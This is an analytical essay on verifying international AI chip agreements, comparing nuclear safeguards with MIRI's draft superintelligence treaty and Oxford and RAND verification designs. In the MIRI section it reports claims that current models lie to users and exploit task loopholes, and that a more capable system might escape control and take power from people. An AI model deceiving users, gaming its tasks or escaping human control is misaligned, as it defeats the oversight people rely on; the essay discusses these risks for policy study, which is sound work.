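Under the June text, the US Commerce Department would hold the central record. Nvidia or whoever ran the landmark servers would hold the timing data, and the data centre's operator would know that its chips had replied. The text gives the host government no access to any of these records. It directs the commerce secretary to determine how the rules should apply in countries whose laws protect data or keep it within their borders, and to be flexible where those laws require it. The secretary would decide how far that flexibility goes.

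The text also exempts chips in the United States from the requirements, which is practical for an anti-smuggling law because it concerns exports. Even so, American officials could have a list of advanced chips in Malaysia, while Malaysian officials could have neither that list nor a similar list for Virginia.

A host government could address the first of these. Because the operator is on its territory, the government could require by law that any data centre taking part in American location checks send it the same information. It could also ask for its own landmark server, if the chips' software would reply to one. Washington might object that a corrupt official could warn a smuggler, which would be a reasonable fear in some countries. But host governments have their own use for the data. Indonesian officials learned that GPUs were missing from Megaspeed's racks only when they raided the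 building, and they might have found out sooner with a shared record.

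## Nuclear inspections as a precedent

Under the Chip Security Act, one government would keep records of chips in every other country. Many people would rather give that job to an international agency, usually one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have both proposed an equivalent for AI, but it rejects the idea.

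### The treaty's bargain

Most IAEA inspections are based on the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which nearly every state has joined. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, even if they test a device later.

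| Article | Who it covers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five weapon states | They must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them |
| II | All other members | They must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | They must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | Everyone | They have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to share in equipment and knowledge |
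| VI | Everyone | They must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament |
| X | Everyone | They may leave with three months' notice, if they explain why |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duties of non-weapon states much more precisely than what they get in return. Article III set deadlines for agreeing to inspections, but Article VI has no date for disarmament, and all five weapon states still have nuclear weapons. Article IV promises the "fullest possible exchange" of technology without obliging any particular country to sell a reactor. Any of the five weapon states can also block an amendment to the treaty.

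Members meet every few years to review the treaty. In May 2026, for the third conference in a row, they failed to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but its members can't agree on how well they are complying with it.

### Declared material and hidden sites

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to find out whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each plant lists its uranium and plutonium by type, quantity, form and location, and the government sends the list to the IAEA. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, apply seals and install cameras to check the list. They count material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium.

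This works against a government that takes material from a declared plant, but not one that builds a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large Iraqi weapons programme that the IAEA's annual visits had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The IAEA responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to sign.

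The protocol covers everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours', and take environmental samples elsewhere, according to an IAEA leaflet. These samples can reveal uranium work because it leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. But inspectors may not check a state's extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", according to *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from PNNL, an American national laboratory.

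For a state without the protocol, the IAEA can usually conclude only that declared material is still in peaceful use. For a state with the protocol, it can also conclude, after years of evaluation, that there is no undeclared material. By June 2026, the agency had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

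The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept inspections, although all five allow some voluntarily. The American protocol has an exemption for national security. NTI, a Washington non-profit, explains that the protocol is meant to help the IAEA develop better techniques for use in non-weapon states (NTI, 2021).

### The exporters' club

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has about fifty members. They decide by consensus what to sell and on what conditions. The group is not part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and countries that only buy have no vote in the group.

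In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that didn't already have a working plant. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports the objection that the proposal would create a new class of states without nuclear weapons but "trusted" with the technology. A country could comply fully with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still be excluded from that class.

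American chip controls resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the sellers set conditions and the buyers have no say. Both the controls and the group's rules also make exceptions for political reasons. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the treaty, after the United States pressed for it.

### Brazil's hidden centrifuges

Brazil had a secret nuclear weapons programme from 1975 until the late 1980s, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. In 2004 it was about to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. When IAEA inspectors arrived in April, Brazil would not let them see much of the equipment, which was behind panels about two metres high.

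Brazil said it was protecting a trade secret. Its navy had designed a centrifuge with magnetic bearings that it believed gave Brazil a commercial advantage. Two hours' notice reportedly would not have given the plant time to cover the bearings. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, the Wisconsin Project doubted this explanation and thought Brazil was more likely hiding the design's origin, since there was evidence that a German engineer accused of selling centrifuge plans to Iraq had also helped Brazil. Brazilian officials told TerraDaily that they had used the same panels at a pilot plant without objection from the inspectors.

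In October Brazil let the inspectors see the pipes and valves. In November the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement that he said would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently hide the bearings in the first of the plant's four modules but had to redesign the casings for the others. The plan also called for extra surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges.

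Inspectors can learn a lot by measuring uranium as it enters and leaves an enrichment plant, without seeing a centrifuge. Suppose 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in. About 0.71 per cent of it, or 7.1 kg, is uranium-235. If 100 kg of fuel comes out at 4 per cent, it contains 4 kg of uranium-235, and the remaining 3.1 kg should be in the 900 kg of waste. If the waste contains less, some uranium-235 is missing.

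The calculation misses undeclared uranium that enters through one hidden pipe and leaves as product through another, because the declared amounts still balance. Inspectors therefore had more reason to see the pipes than the bearings, and the settlement mostly gave each side what it needed. It left open where the design came from, but the inspectors' job was to check what Brazil did with its uranium.

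### Inspectors from the country next door

Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other's nuclear sites. The two countries were nuclear rivals until they set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each government appoints two of the four members of its governing commission, and each technical section has one head from each country, according to a letter from the two governments that the United Nations published as *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency* (2025).

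The joint inspectorate works alongside the IAEA. The two agencies and the two governments signed an agreement in 1991 under which ABACC sends its accounts to the IAEA and the agencies carry out joint inspections, some of them unannounced. ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities. In 2024 it owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

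This arrangement gives each country direct knowledge of its neighbour's programme, as well as a report from the IAEA. It also gave both countries some bargaining power. Neither had signed the Additional Protocol in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group made it a condition for exports of enrichment technology, but the group accepted a regional system like theirs as a temporary substitute. Both countries are members of the group, so either could have blocked the rule.

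Mutual inspection is most useful when each side has something the other wants to check. That is true of Argentina and Brazil in nuclear technology and of the United States and China in AI, but not of Kenya and the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) suggests regional bodies for checking chips, which could give smaller countries a share in the work.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

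A country that buys all its reactor fuel abroad may worry that suppliers will cut it off for political reasons. It could build its own enrichment plant, but the plant could also make material for bombs. The IAEA set up a fuel bank in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, to give such countries a backup supply, and the bank received its first uranium in 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to run one large reactor for three years. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for it, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett.

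A country can buy uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan at market prices if its supply has been interrupted and it can't get fuel any other way. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved questions about diversion of nuclear material. It does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium, which mattered to developing countries that suspected the bank was meant to keep them dependent. The IAEA owns the uranium, so Kazakhstan can't decide who gets it, although shipments have to cross Russia or China.

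No country drew on the bank in its first five years, but a reserve can reassure buyers without being used. The bank is small, however, and doesn't help countries that can't afford a reactor. It assures access to fuel but doesn't close the gap between rich and poor countries.

A similar reserve of AI chips would be much harder to maintain. Gomes cites an estimate that AI hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about 3 per cent as much after ten years, so a warehouse full of H100s would soon be worth little. Reserving time on regularly updated data centres would make more sense, but the owner or host government could cut off access, whereas nobody abroad can cut off uranium already delivered to a reactor.

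### What an agency for AI would do

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) contains one of the most detailed proposals. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An International AI Agency would then monitor whether their rules met a common standard, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The draft AI treaty examined next would go further and put most AI chips under monitoring.

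Belfield's main argument for the comparison is that the supply chain for chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. His plan assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power, and he concedes that the case for it is much weaker if they don't.

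Certification would be better for Malaysia than the current American licences if the agency published its tests and applied them equally. It would probably be worse for Kenya, which can now import chips without a licence but would first have to set up a regulatory regime. The threat to withhold chips would also work badly against the United States. American companies import their chips from Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its security and is unlikely to cut them off.

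### How chips differ from uranium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. Uranium also has peaceful uses, but inspectors can distinguish them from weapons use by measuring enrichment. Most reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent. An H100 that trains a dangerous model, however, is identical to one that recommends films. Chips also have no natural equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspections, so thresholds such as the American one for remote access are policy choices.

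Inspectors could still count the chips. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors must be as capable as the people they are inspecting to test what a model can do, but not to carry out physical inspections. An agency could therefore start with ordinary technicians. It would need AI experts and much more intrusive access to judge the models.

Chips also leave no radioactive trace, so swabbing a building's floor won't reveal that they were once there. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 IAEA verification tools for possible use in AI and found that several do not depend on radioactivity. One is the IAEA's database of public information, which collects news, trade and scientific reports about each country. Analysts compare these with the government's declarations and the inspectors' findings, so a false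 declaration has to pass several independent checks. Krawec thinks researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. She rates compulsory hardware inventories as much less feasible, because they would need an agency with the power to demand them.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it, but this is a weaker objection to the precedent than it looks. Governments developed nuclear technology, while companies produced 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning advances of 2022, according to Bernabei and colleagues. Yet private companies run reactors in Japan, and the IAEA inspects them because the Japanese government accepted safeguards and made them binding on its companies. AI companies would have more trade secrets to protect, and Resende is a useful precedent for protecting them.

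The speed at which chips become obsolete is a more serious problem. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American plan for international control of nuclear material to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, then three to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another before it came into force. If a chip agreement took eleven years, the chips it listed would be obsolete by the time it took effect. But rapid obsolescence would also make enforcement easier in one respect. An agency would not have to find every old chip, because a country that loses access to new chips falls behind within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for decades.

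### Whom to inspect, and what happens next

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty puts most of the inspection burden on states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that did the same would mostly inspect countries with few chips, while most of the computing power is in the United States. To be of much use for security, it would have to inspect the strongest states first, but inspections of those states are largely voluntary under the nuclear system.

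Those states would also have the most power to ignore it. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the five weapon states each have a veto there and can protect themselves or their allies. A weaker state may instead leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

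Iran shows another limit of inspections, which is that governments still decide how to respond to what inspectors find. Israel and the United States have attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports an AI agency and thinks that chips and nuclear material are more alike than many people believe. But he concedes that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran and that "bombs are still falling".

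The attacks also give governments a reason to hesitate before giving an agency a list of their data centres, because they may worry that an enemy will use it to choose targets. The list would reveal little about the largest data centres, which are visible from space anyway, but it would reveal more about smaller or hidden sites, which inspectors would most need governments to declare.

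## A proposed treaty that would put most AI chips under monitoring

Most plans for an international AI agency leave the details to later negotiations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets them out in fifteen draft articles, with notes on the reasons for each. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop companies from building AI much more capable than people. The agreement would ban training larger general-purpose models, put nearly all AI chips under international monitoring, and allow military force as a last resort against a country that broke the ban. It is the most demanding scheme of this kind that anyone has written out in full. A shorter forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global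 compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide limit on training.

### The danger, and why weaker rules might fail

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues think current methods may well produce such a system before anyone knows how to control it. Training automatically sets a model's hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can read from them what the model will try to do. Existing models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. A far more capable system with the same faults might permanently take control from people.

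The argument does not depend on being sure that AI would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance is far more than governments accept from, say, nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely an extremely bad outcome would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. In that survey, 38 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, while most put it lower.

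Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Tracking only new chips would be easier than finding old ones, but a single hidden cluster could cause the harm the treaty is meant to prevent, even if it held only a small share of the world's chips.

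A limit on training would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms and chips as well as training.

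### Finding the chips and moving them

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and house it at a site open to inspection. Members would also have to give the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a cluster of a few hundred chips would usually have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. After that, moving any of the chips would require two weeks' notice and the inspectorate's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the inspectorate certified its destruction.

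Finding the small clusters would be the hardest part. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect, so governments would have to search sales records, interview technicians and run sting operations. Under the draft's timetable, governments are expected to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day but have two years to find those between 16 and 100. That is much longer than the 120-day deadline, so a government with few investigators could break the agreement even if it hid nothing.

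The inspectorate would monitor sites continuously and could use resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and eventually devices in the chips. If it couldn't tell whether a site was obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The permitted methods include disabling chips remotely, under the control of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China.

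### The limits on training

The draft sets its limits in total FLOP. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, would take to reach them.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 18 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report and approval beforehand | 18 days to 5 years |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than 6 months |
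| Any run above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 5 years |

Sixteen H100s running at a realistic 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4). At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 per cent of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

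By either calculation, a small laboratory could cross the first threshold, but reaching the last one would be impractical. The limit on further training is easier to evade. Someone with 16 chips and a powerful model downloaded from the internet could reach 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks to six months without an inspector ever seeing the chips.

The draft would ban training runs above a tenth of the compute level at which the European Union's extra duties begin. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model with that much compute. BLOOM, a smaller model, would have needed approval. Companies and users could keep running existing larger models.

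For a run that needs approval, the developer would show the inspectorate all its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing before training began. The inspectorate could pause the run later if the model looked dangerous. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

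### What a university could do

Suppose a Kenyan university has two servers with eight H100s each. Sixteen H100s is exactly the limit, so the university doesn't have to move or declare them. This much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A university in a compute-poor state is therefore more likely to be below the limit than above it.

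It could use those chips to adapt an existing model of 8 billion weights to Swahili in less than a day. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word), so adapting the model with 10 billion tokens of text would take 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a model of the same size from scratch on a trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 88 days, and would require an American and a Chinese official to come to the campus and sign.

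The university would reach the limit when it replaced its servers. The draft also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Sixteen H200s have the same computing power but more than 2,200 gigabytes of memory. A single eight-chip server of the latest generation would exceed the limit on computing power too, because each of its chips has more than twice the computing power of an H100. The inspectorate could change the limit, but Scher and colleagues expect it might have to go down, perhaps to the equivalent of eight H100s.

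The restrictions on research could harm the university more than the limit on chips. They would cover new ways to train general-purpose models with far less computation, and ways to train them across many small sites. Both would be especially useful to people with few chips. The draft would also ban teaching or publishing research that the inspectorate classed as prohibited. The university's staff could still build a system to diagnose malaria, since the draft encourages work on specific applications.

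### Votes, inspections and the supply of chips

The Executive Council would set policy, appoint the inspectorate's head and make decisions by consensus, so the United States and China would each have a veto. They could admit other countries to the Council, but the draft doesn't require them to. Other members could propose changes, attend a review conference every three years, join Council debates by invitation and send a representative to the division that classifies research. They would have no vote on amendments, which would take effect as soon as the Council agreed. An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, binds only the states that ratify it.

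The United States and China would also be the only members entitled to everything the inspectorate received or produced. They would supply the inspectors who approve training runs and the auditors who work inside sensitive research organisations, and would interview researchers in other countries. In return, Council members would pay the inspectorate's regular budget.

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice. But the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory, while Brazil could not. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. They also rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each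 other's countries. That might reassure the two governments, but Brazil has no comparable way to check on either.

The Council would have similar power over the supply chain. Inspectors would follow every AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, subject to the inspectorate's approval. Sales of the machines that make AI chips, even between members, would need the Council's consensus, so ASML could not send one to Japan if Washington or Beijing objected.

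Taiwan's position would be especially awkward, because few governments recognise it as a state and Beijing claims it as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without joining, as it has done with the nuclear treaty. Taiwan would then open its most valuable factories to an inspectorate over which Beijing had a veto.

### Leaving the agreement or staying out

A member could leave with a year's notice. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. By leaving, Malaysia would lose its AI data centres and South Korea would lose much of its chip industry. The draft describes withdrawal as a right each member has "in exercising its national sovereignty", but losses like these would deter most governments from leaving.

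Staying out would also restrict a country's access to chips. The coalition would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. It would also control their purchases of any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban that too.

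If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions. It would have to explain its target publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the action, but the draft doesn't require the member to get its permission beforehand.

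This power is broad because the treaty's definitions count any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A non-member that trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore become a target, even though that model is not considered capable of destroying humanity.

The legal basis is also weak. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind a country that never joined, and a treaty between other states can't take away that country's rights.

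### Who would end up with computing power

The agreement would restrict the largest owners most. If all of Google's roughly five million H100-equivalents could run together at 40 per cent of peak, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten minutes. Google could still run existing models on them, but could not train a larger successor. The United States would lose its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, while a country with no plans to train large models would give up much less.

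The treaty could still make the existing distribution permanent. American and Chinese companies would keep models they had trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while newcomers could use no more than 10²⁴. The Council could also limit world production of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". If most new chips replaced old ones in the same data centres, Africa and Latin America would stay near their present 3 per cent.

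Concentration would also make the inspectors' work easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that centralising computing power, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is crucial. The 2025 draft's list of immediate steps includes keeping advanced chip production and hardware in a small group of countries. An agency with a fixed budget would therefore have a reason to discourage new data centres in poor countries.

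The articles promise members little computing power. They allow members to own chips and buy more, but they don't oblige anyone to supply or pay for them. In a follow-up post, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial uses, and offering lower-income members technical help and cost-sharing. These would be valuable to a company like Qhala in Kenya, which already rents computing power abroad. But they are only suggestions, and the draft lacks even a vague promise to share technology like the one in the nuclear treaty. An article reserving a fixed share of the coalition's computing time for members without large data centres would give those countries a firmer reason to join.

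As under Belfield's certification plan, Malaysia might gain from the end of American licences, while Kenya would lose some freedom. Under the treaty, however, both would depend on China as well as the United States. This could protect them in a dispute with the United States, but it would also give China a veto over their chip supply.

### Whether the danger justifies the loss of sovereignty

The agreement would be intrusive. Foreign inspectors would read training data, and governments would track researchers' jobs, a power some of them would probably abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave a superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They also point out that American nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors. The draft offers lighter inspections for sensitive military and intelligence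 sites, but this would mostly help states that have such sites, and a secret project would be easiest to hide there.

Monitoring would probably have to be more intrusive now than in the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that simply running existing models could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once it could, inspectors would need to monitor how people used models as well as how they trained them. Models have become much better at AI research since then.

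Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that two countries would dominate everyone else by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small Council can react quickly. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that the ban would apply to the superpowers too, and compares the agreement to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate against a common enemy, but such alliances end when the enemy is beaten. This agreement has no end date, and the United States and China would decide when the danger had passed.

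*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers the objection about force by arguing that governments that understood the danger would want to join. Even North Korea, it argues, doesn't seek its own destruction, and a clear threat of force would deter the few leaders who disagreed. This is reasonable if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. But if a government sincerely puts the risk at one in a thousand, the coalition would be threatening to bomb it over a disagreement about a forecast.

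MIRI's main argument about sovereignty is that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state. If it escaped control, no government would have any authority left. Even if its owners could control it, other countries might be at their mercy. In a LessWrong post, eva b uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the usual response of middle powers, which is to ally with a superpower and hope it will respect their sovereignty after it has won. Limits that every country accepts could therefore leave each of them with more independence than an uncontrolled race would.

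That is a good argument for inspecting data centres in Brazil if the danger is real and a milder agreement wouldn't prevent it, but it doesn't justify denying Brazil a vote on amendments. Other members could vote on amendments without weakening the ban, for example if loosening a limit required both the Council's consensus and a majority of all members. Emergency changes could still be quick, because the draft already lets the inspectorate's head tighten a limit for thirty days.

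Countries that accept the danger have other options. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers demand a slowdown and, if that fails, insist that the United States design any superintelligence to refuse to crush them. The LessWrong post proposes that middle powers start a coalition using MIRI's articles on training, chips and research, and put growing economic pressure on the superpowers to join. Brazil could then help write the rules from the start, but it would be imposing sanctions on the countries that supply its chips.

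## Verification designs that reveal less and share control

Under MIRI's draft treaty, developers would show inspectors their code and data, and the United States and China would control the inspectorate. Many governments would object to letting foreigners read a military model or a company's trade secrets, and to giving another country the power to stop their chips. Several research groups have designed checks that try to avoid these problems. Machines would examine the secrets, people would see only the result, and no single state could change the rules.

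### What a treaty could verify

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) examines which AI agreements governments could check. The report, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a future treaty has to cover that work in detail. A method that works under these assumptions should also work if some of them turn out to be wrong.

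| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge | Information on AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share resources | AI chips | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
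| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and running models | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Limits on how they behave | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons come last because they move around and armies keep secret how the weapons work. Data centres stay in one place, so inspectors can examine the hardware and then monitor it.

Governments could already verify agreements to share and pool chips, the kind that would help compute-poor states most, without new inspection technology. However, sharing depends on settling fears of misuse, which would be hard because those fears are also why the United States restricts chip exports.

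### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, looks more closely at the tools inspectors could use to check work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things about a country: that its declared work happened as described, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres did no other large job, and that it had no hidden data centres. The study identifies six kinds of evidence, called layers, each of which could in principle help establish all four.

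| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Hackers have broken many such features, and inspectors may distrust the maker |
| Devices on network connections | Whether the traffic between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips did more work than the operator declared | Measurements are imprecise |
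| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff decide to report | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Violations that staff reveal by accident | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Other countries can't easily check it |

The layers back each other up because a cheat who gets past one often risks being caught by another. A government falsifying the chips' records would need engineers to find a flaw or alter a design, and any of them might talk. A government hiding a data centre underwater to avoid satellites would have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one there. But a cheat can choose which rule to break, so the system is only as strong as its weakest answer to the four questions. For example, excellent records from known data centres don't make up for failing to find hidden ones.

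The human layers of verification could start soonest because they need no new hardware. They work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. As AI takes over engineering work, fewer people will be able to notice a violation.

The intelligence layer would be much more useful to some countries than to others. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones, since the United States and China each have their own reasons to watch the other. This might reassure Brazil about a violation that either superpower wanted to expose, but it would not help with one that both preferred to ignore.

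### One training run, from commitment to verdict

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A Brazilian company declares that it will train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 44 days on 4,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A check that combined the Oxford and RAND designs could work like this:

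1. **Commitment.** The company divides the run into 1,000 segments of about an hour each. After each segment, its system saves the weights and sends the inspectors a hash, a short string calculated from the weights, code and data. Any change to these would produce a different string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the data.
2. **Sampling.** When the run is over, the inspectors choose 30 segments at random. The company can't tidy up those segments now, because it has already committed to all 1,000.
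3. **Delivery.** The company sends the weights, code and data for the 30 segments, in encrypted form, to a data centre in a neutral country. Both sides have already inspected its machines. A computer there recalculates the hashes and confirms that they match.
4. **Recomputation.** The neutral data centre runs each segment again and compares the result with the weights the company saved. Small differences are normal, since chips can round numbers in slightly different ways. With 500 H100s, this takes about a week and a half.
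5. **Testing.** The computers add up the operations in the declared run. They also test the finished model with questions that the inspectors have written and the company has not seen.
6. **Verdict.** Both sides receive a pass or a fail, and the data centre deletes the company's data.

Inspectors have to rerun far more segments to catch a small deception than a large one. If the company had falsified 100 of the 1,000 segments, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it had falsified only ten, the chance would be 26 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the inspectors would have to rerun about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the job.

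A dishonest company might also design code and data that reproduce well even though it never did the declared training. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

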